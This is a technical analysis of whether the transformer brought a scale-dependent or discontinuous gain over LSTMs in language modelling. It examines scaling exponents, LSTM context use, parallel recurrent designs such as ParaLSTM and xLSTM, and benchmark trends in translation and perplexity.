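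The gap grows because the two exponents differ. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the rounded fits give an annual rise of 48% if $C$ is the LSTM's compute and 73% if it is the transformer's. The published figure of 63% lies between the two. The arithmetic is sound, and it means that a steady trend measured against an old reference does not guarantee any progress relative to today's models.

A laboratory with a large budget would have gained far more from the same set of ideas than a university group with a small one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times for a 2023 transformer over an LSTM at 2023 budgets, the product of 352 from the change of architecture, 3.7 from dividing compute better and about 2.6 from everything else they counted. At $10^{16}$ FLOPs, the total could be only about 20.

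The example of zero progress assumes that mixture-of-experts layers save a factor of two at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, disputes this. It cites two estimates, a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain grows with compute. If either is right, the same series of models would show some progress against dense transformers too. This weakens the example but supports the broader claim, because it adds another method whose benefit depends on scale.

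### How well the experiments pin down the gain

The statistical margins of error on the text exponents are at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues say that the larger uncertainties come from the tuning, the data and the estimate of irreducible loss. The irreducible loss estimate seems to matter least, since the exponents and the total gain changed relatively little when they varied it from 1.6 to 2.2.

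The LSTM's curve is based on a narrow range of compute, roughly tenfold, and its largest run used about $10^{17}$ FLOPs at six operations per parameter per token. The gain of 29 is already an extrapolation, because on the rounded curve the LSTM would need about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs to reach that loss. The 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five more orders of magnitude.

At the other threshold, a loss of 5.3, individual training runs provide a check on the fitted curves. Compute read from the runs gives the modern transformer a gain of 5.9 over the LSTM, compared with 7.9 from the curves, and a gain of 2.7 over the retro, 2017-style transformer. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that the retro transformer needed only about 2.2 times less compute than the LSTM at this loss, whereas the curves imply about 5.9 times less. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the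 transformer reaches this threshold at around $10^{15}$ FLOPs, below the range of the fit. Still, the runs show that the transformer's advantage in 2017 may have been quite modest at small scales.

The LSTMs also had most of their parameters in the vectors for their vocabulary. The largest had 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so these vectors took up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded vocabulary vectors from their counts because including them obscured the scaling trend. A curve fitted to networks made up mostly of these vectors may not hold for networks made up mostly of recurrent layers. Gundlach and colleagues tried a second LSTM layer, but it made the results worse at every size and lowered the exponent.

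Two settings affected how much of the text each design could use, and because they worked in opposite directions, the net effect could go either way. Gundlach and colleagues passed the LSTM's training signal back through only 32 steps, while the transformer could learn from relations anywhere within the 128 tokens, which put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But sequences of 128 tokens also leave out the later part of a long context, where Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers did better.

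Tuning may be the most serious problem. The researchers adjusted the LSTM's learning rates as carefully as the transformer's, but took most of its other settings from earlier work on small datasets. One of these, dropout, did a lot of harm on web text. A 64-unit LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. According to the LSTM's fitted curve, getting the same improvement from scale would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer at small scale. The researchers corrected that setting, but other borrowed settings may be wrong too. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

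Finding good settings for large transformers took years, and nobody has put comparable effort into large LSTMs. That effort could matter, because researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse than the Adam optimiser for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap between the two.

A small error in the exponents has a large effect on the total. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs at its measured value. The total gain of 3,360 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh because it also changes the predictions for sizes they tested. The first test, applied to $f(C)$ alone with the modern transformer's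 curve held fixed, gives a gain of about 130 to 890 at $10^{22}$ FLOPs, instead of 340.

A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents is only 0.0065, which is small for this kind of research. Gundlach and colleagues cite other transformer studies with exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, and one with 0.154 that used different data and a different tokeniser. Exponents vary more across these transformer studies than between the LSTM and the transformer in the Gundlach study, so comparing the two designs is meaningful only when both train on the same data. Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.050 is not comparable either, because they did not subtract an irreducible loss.

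The published totals have also changed. In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about double the current figure, although the share that depended on scale was about the same, close to 90%. The 2017 estimate has fallen from 91 to 77; Forethought quotes the higher figure from an earlier version.

These problems make the size of the gain very uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the finding that it grows with compute. For the gain to stay constant, the LSTM's exponent would have to rise by nearly 40%, from 0.067 to 0.093. Droppo and Elibol also found a larger exponent for the transformer, using different data and LSTMs that had residual connections and more suitable shapes. But there are only two direct comparisons, both at small scale, so a study of larger, well-tuned LSTMs could still overturn the result.

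### Can a change of architecture alter an exponent?

Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and Bansal as evidence against their own position, but the conflict is smaller than it appears. The earlier experiments varied data, and two designs can share an exponent for data while differing in their exponent for compute. The Chinchilla work described the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, as

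$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training compute is about $6ND$ FLOPs. If a developer divides it between $N$ and $D$ in the best way, the reducible loss falls as

$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The Chinchilla values of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$ give a compute exponent of 0.15. A hypothetical design with the same $\beta$ but an $\alpha$ of 0.20 would gain less from additional parameters, and its compute exponent would be 0.12. An experiment that varied only the data would give the same exponent for both designs, even though the hypothetical one would fall further behind as compute budgets grew. Bansal and colleagues compared their three designs at a single size, so they could not have detected this difference.

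Bansal and colleagues concluded that minor adjustments to an architecture raise or lower its scaling curve without changing the slope. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same within the transformer family, where four design changes and a change of optimiser hardly affected the exponent. It is still unclear whether a larger change, such as replacing recurrence with attention, alters the slope.

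Research on other architectures suggests that large changes can matter. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs, including standard transformers, transformers with forms of attention that need less computation, convolutional networks, and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They found that architecture affects scaling and that the best design at one size may not be the best at another. Two curves with the same exponent and the same irreducible loss never cross, so a change in ranking suggests that the designs differ in at least one of these, unless the gaps were small enough for chance or tuning to reorder them. These results are about architecture in general, not the LSTM in particular.

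*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a more recent example from outside language, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks are built so that when a molecule rotates, the predicted forces rotate with it. When that symmetry matched the task, it changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. This case is unusually favourable because the designers knew an exact fact about the problem and could build it in. Language has no known rule of that kind, so the example shows that architecture can alter an exponent but gives little evidence of how often it does.

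Token position may explain why these findings differ. If an LSTM matches a transformer near the start of a text but falls behind later, the two could have equal slopes on short sentences and different slopes on long documents. Bansal and colleagues used sentences, and their hybrid could also use attention. No published experiment seems to have fitted exponents to both designs at several context lengths, which would test this explanation directly.

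The lower exponent may also be specific to the old LSTM rather than shared by recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, the 2024 redesign of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute.

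## Why LSTMs fell behind, and whether they could have scaled

Three explanations could account for the LSTM's decline in language modelling. The first is that training could not run in parallel across the tokens of a text, so chips sat idle. The second is that the LSTM's fixed-size state lost detail from far back in the text. The third is that researchers stopped improving LSTMs once they had an alternative.

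There is direct evidence for the first two, but the third is hard to test. Since 2024, researchers have trained redesigned LSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters, which reach similar or lower loss than transformers. But these models differ too much from the LSTM of 2017 to show that it would have done the same.

### Idle chips

An LSTM leaves a GPU idle partly because each step has to wait for the one before. Each step also moves a lot of data for little arithmetic, as Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *M²RNN*. The GPU splits the work of multiplying the weight matrix by the previous output among many small processors. At the next step every processor needs the results of all the others, so those results have to pass through the GPU's slow main memory.

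The penalty depends on the length of the text. In *ParaRNN*, an Apple project, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found that a parallel method ran up to 665 times faster than unoptimised step-by-step code. RNMT+, Google's updated LSTM translator of 2018, took only 1.7 to 2 times as much GPU time as the big transformer. It translated single sentences, and a GPU can process many of those at once. Idle chips were therefore a moderate problem in translation and a much larger one for models that read thousands of tokens at a time.

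Comparing the designs at equal FLOPs shows whether idle time was the LSTM's only problem, because FLOP counts exclude time the hardware spends idle. In translation, the LSTM-based RNMT+ used slightly fewer FLOPs than the transformer and scored slightly higher. But in language modelling, Gundlach and colleagues found a lower scaling exponent for the LSTM even when they measured compute in FLOPs. Slow training may have contributed indirectly by limiting how many experiments researchers could run, but it can't directly explain a higher loss for the same number of operations.

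### What an LSTM retains from earlier text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues tested how a trained LSTM uses its context. They trained a three-layer model with 1,150 units per layer on Penn Treebank and on two million words of Wikipedia, using the method of Merity, Keskar and Socher. They then cut, shuffled or replaced parts of the preceding text and measured how much the predictions worsened.

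The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. Removing all context more than 150 tokens back on Penn Treebank, or 250 on Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only 1%. Predictions of rare words depended on more than 200 tokens of context, those of frequent words on about 50, and those of determiners such as "the" on about 10.

Word order mattered over a much shorter distance. Shuffling words within a 20-token window had little effect unless the window covered the most recent 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with unrelated text did. The LSTM's state evidently held rough information about the topic of that distant text, but very little about its word order.

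Khandelwal and colleagues also studied words that had already appeared in the text, which a model could copy. The table shows how much perplexity rose on Penn Treebank when they removed part of a 300-token context.

| What they removed | Word also appears in the last 50 tokens | Word appears only further back |
|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond the last 50 tokens | about 3.5% | 12% |
| Only the earlier appearances of the word itself | almost 9% | 2% |

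For nearby words, the earlier appearance was what helped. For distant ones it hardly mattered, and the model relied on the surrounding topic instead.

A second experiment, with a "neural cache", showed that the information was still useful. The cache stores the LSTM's past outputs along with the word that followed each one, compares the current output with all of them, and raises the probability of words that followed similar outputs. This is a simple form of attention added to a finished model. Without the cache, perplexity on words that had appeared only in distant text was 28% higher on Penn Treebank and 53% higher on Wikipedia. However, the cache worsened predictions of words that had not appeared before.

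Language itself may explain part of the pattern, because word order 100 tokens back may not help any model much. But Dai and colleagues found that Transformer-XL gained from much more distant text than an LSTM did, which suggests that the LSTM was missing something. It is less clear that its state was too small. Khandelwal and colleagues varied the number of units, the number of layers and how far back training signals travelled, and the effective context stayed about the same. If storage space had been the only limit, a larger state should have extended the effective context.

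### Copying and state tracking

Mathematical results make the weakness of a fixed-size state more precise. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered a model that reads a random string and must then repeat it. After the last symbol, everything the model knows about the string is in its state, and each state leads to only one output. A model with $|S|$ possible states can therefore reproduce at most $|S|$ different strings. For strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, this gives

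$$\text{error rate} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

The memory needed to copy a string grows in proportion to the string's length, whatever the model's design or number of parameters. A transformer meets this requirement because it keeps a record of every position. Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough. The model finds where the last $n$ symbols appeared before and outputs the symbol that followed them. This fails only if some run of $n$ symbols occurs twice. For a random string of length $L$ drawn from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, the probability of that is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. With 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, matching five letters at a time keeps the probability of failure under 1%.

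The theorem is less damaging to LSTMs than it may appear. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 32-bit numbers, and an LSTM of any useful size has a far larger state than that. Yet when Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM to copy strings of up to 300 letters, it did not learn the task, even when they scored it letter by letter. It did learn to copy shorter strings. The LSTM did not learn to use the capacity it had, which fits Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that a larger state did not lengthen the context an LSTM used.

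The comparison was uneven because the LSTM had about 40 million parameters and the transformers about 160 million. Jelassi and colleagues could not get a larger LSTM to train. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. As the strings grew longer than that, the LSTM's accuracy fell almost immediately to zero, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

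State tracking, by contrast, favors recurrent networks over transformers. Suppose a text describes five cups in a row and a long series of swaps, and the task is to say where one cup ended up. A recurrent network can update the arrangement after every swap, and a small state is enough because there are only 120 possible arrangements. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions at once. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that covers extremely parallel computation. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, tracking five objects is outside this class. The same applies to following chess moves written as pairs of squares and to running computer code.

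In their experiments, a recurrent network with one layer learned to track such rearrangements, and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. However, the proof concerns sequences of unlimited length, and a transformer with more layers can handle longer sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformer language models do learn to track swaps. One method the models learn combines neighbouring swaps, then neighbouring pairs of swaps, and so on, so the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. But transformers still failed when Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, wrote the task as program code with occasional printed results.

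A benchmark of 15 artificial tasks gives similar results. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) lists them for models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on up to 500. The LSTM succeeded at five tasks and the transformer at two. In deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, the LSTM scored 100% and the transformer 52%, about the same as guessing. Both failed to duplicate a string, so a transformer's ability to copy also depends on how researchers train it and encode positions.

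The LSTM lost despite being better at following long chains of changes. In ordinary text, a model probably needs to do this far less often than it needs to reuse an earlier name or phrase, so being good at reuse lowers its average loss more.

### Whether research on LSTMs stopped too early

If LSTMs fell behind because researchers abandoned them, we would expect them to have been improving right up to the switch, and to have improved again once researchers returned to them. They were still improving before the switch in both language modelling and translation, although much of the improvement came from better training methods that could also be used for transformers.

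Some of the ingredients of the later redesigns were also available early. The parallel algorithm ParaRNN depends on dates from the 1980s. Danieli and colleagues mention that Lei and others tried a simplified LSTM cell much like ParaRNN's in 2018, to speed up step-by-step processing. But the proposal to apply Newton's method to long sequences of network operations came only in 2023. If the field had stayed committed to LSTMs, it might have combined these ideas sooner.

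This explanation is hard to separate from the other two, because both gave researchers good reasons to leave LSTMs. LSTM experiments took a long time because training was slow, and making the models larger helped less because they used distant text poorly.

### ParaRNN: solving all the steps at once

Danieli and colleagues removed the need to process tokens in order. They treat a recurrent network as a set of equations, one per token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the whole state (for an LSTM, both $c$ and $h$). The usual procedure solves them from first to last. Newton's method starts with a guess for every state at once and then corrects all the guesses together. If $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the previous state, the correction $\delta_t$ follows

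$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t$$

This is another recurrence, but a linear one, so two steps can merge into one:

$$\delta_t = J_t J_{t-1}\,\delta_{t-2} + (J_t r_{t-1} + r_t)$$

Processors can merge neighbouring steps, then merge the results, and so on, which takes 11 rounds for a text of 2,048 tokens. Three Newton corrections were enough in all the tests, so the text needs about 33 rounds instead of 2,048 steps.

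A small invented example shows how quickly the corrections work. It uses $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs 1, 0 and 0. Processing the inputs in order gives states of 0.762, 0.363 and 0.180. The method's starting guess ignores the previous state and gives 0.762, 0 and 0. One correction gives 0.762, 0.363 and 0.182, and a second gives the exact answer.

The difficulty is the size and number of the matrices $J_t$. For a state of 1,024 numbers, each matrix has about a million entries, and there is one matrix for every token. Danieli and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the cell. In an ordinary LSTM, each unit's gates depend on the previous outputs of all the units. In their version, ParaLSTM, each unit's gates depend only on that unit's own past, so nearly all the entries of $J_t$ are zero. Layers between the recurrent ones mix information across units. Danieli and colleagues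 also made this change to the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM introduced in 2014, to produce ParaGRU.

They replaced the attention in a modern transformer with these cells, and added short convolutions and gated normalisation from Mamba, a recent recurrent design with linear state updates. They trained both versions, along with a transformer and Mamba2, at four sizes, using the same number of tokens for every design at each size. The last column is ParaLSTM's loss minus the transformer's, calculated from the perplexities.

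| Parameters | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 | +0.08 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 | +0.02 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 | −0.04 |

ParaLSTM started behind the transformer but overtook it as the models grew, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues' exponents would suggest for the old LSTM. Some of this may reflect a weak transformer at the larger sizes, because Mamba2 also increased its lead over the transformer. ParaLSTM's loss gap to Mamba2 narrowed from 0.11 to 0.07 between 400 million and 1 billion parameters, then changed little. The texts were also only 2,048 tokens long, which limits how much a fixed-size state can hurt performance.

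Scores on standard tests were less consistent. These are the percentages of correct answers at 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 34.3 | 39.7 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 63.0 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| WinoGrande, resolving ambiguous references | 61.5 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 65.2 |
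| PIQA, physical common sense | 75.0 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 23.1 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 |

ParaLSTM beat the transformer on four of the six tests, but the MMLU scores are all close to chance, and three different models scored 42.2 on OpenBookQA, which is an unlikely coincidence. At 2.9 billion parameters, ParaLSTM did worse than the transformer on five of the six tests, including 24.2% against 30.7% on ARC-Challenge, even though its perplexity was slightly lower.

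Speed was no longer a serious obstacle. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 715 milliseconds with ParaLSTM, 38% longer than the transformer's 520. But Mishra and colleagues are sceptical of the method. They argue that restricting each unit to its own past substantially reduces what the network can compute. They also argue that nobody knows in advance how many Newton corrections a new design will need, so processing the tokens in order may be more efficient.

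### xLSTM: a larger state and simpler gates

The xLSTM of 2024 changes the cell in a different way. Its largest models consist entirely of a version called mLSTM, which replaces the LSTM's vector of memory cells with a matrix. For each token the network computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, as in attention, and updates the matrix by

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{T}$$

The output depends on $C_t q_t$, which retrieves the values whose keys resemble the query. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ come from the LSTM, but they now depend only on the current input, not on the previous output. That makes the recurrence linear, so training can run in parallel without Newton's method.

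The matrix also gives the network far more memory per parameter. With keys and values of 256 numbers each, the state has 65,536 entries. An ordinary LSTM with a state that large would need a recurrent weight matrix of more than four billion entries for each gate.

The mLSTM probably loses the LSTM's advantage in state tracking. Its update is a linear recurrence that only rescales each part of the old state before adding to it, and Merrill and colleagues' proof covers recurrences of this form.

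*xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares this design with a Llama 2-style transformer across 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and compute ranged from $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute.

xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer with the same compute, but loss fell at almost the same rate for both as compute increased. In runs with 22 training tokens per parameter, the fitted exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. These fits do not subtract an irreducible loss, so they are not comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' exponents. If the difference between the two exponents is real, xLSTM's saving in compute would shrink by about a third with every thousandfold increase in budget, but a difference of 0.003 could easily be noise.

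xLSTM's lead appears to come from cheaper computation per token. When each design used the best model size for its budget, the losses of both fell close to a single line when plotted against the number of parameters. At equal compute xLSTM could simply afford a larger model, because its cost rises more slowly with the length of the text than the cost of attention does. Most of the runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, and the advantage increased with length. On the much shorter texts that language models used in 2017 and 2018, it would have been smaller.

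xLSTM's developers ran the study and measured only loss, and a model can have a low loss but a weak memory. Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba models predicted text better than transformers of similar size but were much worse at looking up a number in a phone book placed in the context.

### How much of the old LSTM is left

| Design | Effect of the previous output or state on the next step | State | Training across tokens |
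|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2017 | every unit affects every gate | vectors | in order |
| ParaLSTM, 2025 | each unit affects only its own gates | vectors | in parallel, by Newton's method |
| mLSTM, 2024 | the old state is only rescaled | matrix | in parallel |
| M²RNN, 2026 | non-linear update, with a forget gate that ignores the state | matrix | in order |

ParaLSTM and xLSTM both drop the connection from every unit to every gate, which forced the 2017 LSTM to process its input one step at a time. They also have feed-forward layers between the recurrent ones, as transformers do between attention layers, and use the newer optimisers and normalisation that developers had refined on transformers. They show that gated recurrence can scale to 7 billion parameters, but not that the 2017 LSTM would have scaled that far, even with the same budget.

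Gaudreault and Mao kept more of the original gating in their Parallel Recursive LSTM, which combines neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines those pairs, and so on up a tree. It succeeded at six of the 15 artificial tasks, one more than the ordinary LSTM, but did much worse on two kinds of arithmetic. They have not tested it on language modelling.

The most direct evidence about the old design comes from Mishra and colleagues, who kept a non-linear recurrence but enlarged the state. They conclude that LSTMs and GRUs model language poorly mainly because their states are small, not because their steps are non-linear. In their tests, non-linear networks with vector states scored about 20 percentage points below Mamba2 and a similar linear design at retrieving information from real texts. Their own network, which has a matrix state, performed best when combined with attention. In a 7-billion-parameter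 model that alternated recurrent and attention layers, it lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with the linear design. Using their network for just one of the recurrent layers brought similar gains in accuracy and hardly slowed training, so even a network that must process tokens in order can be practical if a model uses it sparingly.

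## Trends in the best results before and after 2017

After the transformer appeared in 2017, the best published scores on English-to-German translation kept rising at about the pace of the previous two and a half years, whereas a sudden jump in capability should have made them rise sharply. Results on two language-modelling benchmarks differ from each other, but neither shows a jump close to ten years' progress. The rate of improvement may have changed around 2017, but training compute was also growing quickly, which could have caused the change even without a new architecture.

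### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the general calculation behind its measure of a jump in years:

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{previous record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

The thresholds are ten years for a moderate discontinuity and a hundred for a large one. The formula subtracts the years elapsed, so a burst of progress that only makes up for a long standstill does not count.

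The earlier rate is the average progress between two data points, not the slope of a line of best fit. The researcher needs at least two earlier points and has to judge where the trend begins and whether it is linear or exponential. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, because a surprising point means little when the earlier data are sparse or erratic. That condition is hard to meet in machine learning, where benchmarks are often only a few years old.

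### English-to-German translation

The table gives scores on newstest2014 for systems trained on the competition's own data. The two earliest rows come from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015), and most of the later single-model scores are in NLP-progress's public list of results, *Machine translation*. Each ensemble combines eight models.

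| Date | System | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Recurrent network with attention (Jean and others) | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| August 2015 | LSTM with attention (Luong and colleagues) | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| September 2016 | GNMT | 24.6 | 26.30 |
| January 2017 | MoE | 26.03 | – |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S | 25.16 | 26.36 |
| June 2017 | Transformer, big | 28.4 | – |
| April 2018 | RNMT+ | 28.5 | – |
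| June 2018 | Transformer, big, with improved training | 29.3 | – |
| January 2019 | DynamicConv | 29.7 | – |
| November 2019 | MUSE | 29.9 | – |

Among single models, the record rose from 19.0 to 26.03 in 25 months, or 3.4 points a year. The transformer added 2.37 points five months later:

$$\frac{28.4 - 26.03}{3.37} - 0.42 = 0.70 - 0.42 \approx 0.3 \text{ years}$$

This is a lead of about three months. GNMT had a similar lead in 2016, when it raised the single-model record by 3.7 BLEU points. *Deep Neural Machine Translation with Linear Associative Unit* (2017), published a month before the transformer paper, reported that GNMT was about four points above the best earlier results. The largest BLEU gain on this benchmark therefore came from an LSTM.

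The ensembles improved more slowly, by about 2.0 points a year between December 2014 and May 2017. Even a single transformer was about one year ahead of that trend. Vaswani and colleagues published no ensemble, but one that gained 1.2 to 1.7 points over the single model, as the ConvS2S and GNMT ensembles did, would have been 1.6 to 1.8 years ahead.

Systems trained on additional data belong in a separate series. The phrase-based winner of the 2014 competition scored 20.7 with a language model trained on a huge collection of other text. DeepL, a commercial service, later reported 33.3, and a big transformer with back-translation reached 35.0 in 2018. This series has only one point before 2017, so the test can't be applied to it.

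The ten-year threshold is nearly impossible to reach here. At 3.4 points a year, a moderate discontinuity in June 2017 would have needed a BLEU score of about 61, far above anything on NLP-progress's list. For the actual result to qualify, the earlier trend would have had to be slower than about 0.23 points a year. The test does rule out a jump much larger than the progress of the preceding years, but the field was young and improving quickly, so an advance could matter a great deal without being ten years ahead of the trend.

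The trend flattened after the transformer. The single-model record rose by only 1.5 points between June 2017 and November 2019, about 0.6 points a year. More than half of that gain came from training the same big transformer better, and DynamicConv set its record with convolutions in place of self-attention. The slowdown is only weak evidence against the transformer having a better scaling exponent, because all these systems trained on the same few million sentence pairs, which limits how much more compute can help. The score of 35.0 with additional data shows that translation still had room to improve.

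### Two language-modelling benchmarks

For language models, the test is easier to apply to the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A steady fall in loss corresponds to a constant percentage fall in perplexity.

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported a baseline perplexity of 67.6 for a model that counts short word sequences. HyperAI's *Language Modelling On One Billion Word* lists 51.3 for the same paper's recurrent network combined with such a model. Google's LSTM reached 30.0 in February 2016, and a recurrent network with mixture-of-experts layers reached 28.0 in January 2017. Between the 51.3 and 28.0 results, the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.20 a year.

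The larger version of Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 21.8 in January 2019. That lowered the loss by another 0.25 in two years, which would have taken about 1.3 years at the earlier rate, so progress on this benchmark slowed slightly. An ensemble that included Google's 2016 LSTMs had already reached 23.7. The smaller Transformer-XL, a single model, scored almost the same three years later, at 23.5, so mixing ensembles and single models in one series would hide most of the improvement. GPT-2's score of 42.16 belongs in neither series because the model had not trained on the benchmark's text.

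The transformer's largest lead is on WikiText-103. HyperAI's *Language Modelling On Wikitext 103* lists a convolutional network with a perplexity of 37.2 and an LSTM at 48.7, both from December 2016. The QRNN lowered perplexity to 33.0 in March 2018. Six months later, a transformer with 247 million parameters scored 20.5, which is a loss 0.48 nats lower than the QRNN's.

| Starting point, December 2016 | Fall in loss per year to March 2018 | Transformer's progress at that rate | Discontinuity |
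|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 37.2 | 0.10 | 5.0 years | 4.5 years |
| LSTM, 48.7 | 0.31 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

The convolutional network had the better score, so the test as defined gives 4.5 years. But this trend has only two points, 15 months apart, and would be much steeper for recurrent networks alone. The transformer had about 60% more parameters than the QRNN, so part of the improvement probably came from scale. LSTMs with a cache, such as one that scored 40.8, are a separate case because the cache draws on the test text as the model reads it.

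### A trend fitted to 231 models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by a group from the research organisation Epoch AI and two universities, pools far more data. The group collected perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They had enough information to use 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and usually included no more than three from any one paper.

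Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on parameters $N$ and training data $D$. They assumed that better methods make a given network or data set behave like a larger one, and that this effect grows exponentially with the publication year $Y$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{y}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{y}(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha_y$ and $\beta_y$ measure how fast methods improve. The group tried about 90 versions of the model and tested how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it. In its preferred version, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The median halving time across versions was 7.5 months.

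To isolate the transformer's effect, they multiplied the whole expression for loss by a fitted constant when the model was a transformer. Comparing 103 transformers with 127 other models, they found that the transformer lowered the loss by 5.4%. At a budget of $10^{25}$ FLOPs, they estimated that this was equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the gain was 8.4. The first version of the paper had estimated the gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

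The conversion from loss to compute is very sensitive to the fitted exponent. A 5.4% reduction in loss is equivalent to 9.6 times the compute only because the fitted curves are very flat, with loss falling roughly as $C^{-0.025}$. If the exponent were twice as large, the same reduction would be equivalent to only about 3.1 times the compute.

The paper also cites a 61-fold saving, which is apparently the source of the 60-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues compared with their own. The 61-fold figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and measures the saving over a 2014 translation model on English-to-French, so it includes three years of other improvements, including attention.

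The Epoch group equates the 9.6-fold gain with nearly two years of progress in methods. At that rate, even if the whole gain had arrived on one day, it would have been well short of a ten-year discontinuity. But the group averaged the rate over a period that includes the transformer, while AI Impacts would use only the earlier trend. If methods before the transformer had taken about three years to double the effectiveness of compute, a 9.6-fold gain would be worth ten years of progress.

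The group also tested for a single change of pace by allowing different rates of progress before and after a cutoff year. Progress was much faster after a cutoff at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster after cutoffs in 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that the test had little power to detect smaller ones. The transformer also doesn't explain the timing well. The earliest decoder-only transformer in their data dates from 2018, so a break caused by such models should show up at least as clearly with the 2018 cutoff. Sparse data before 2017 may be a better explanation.

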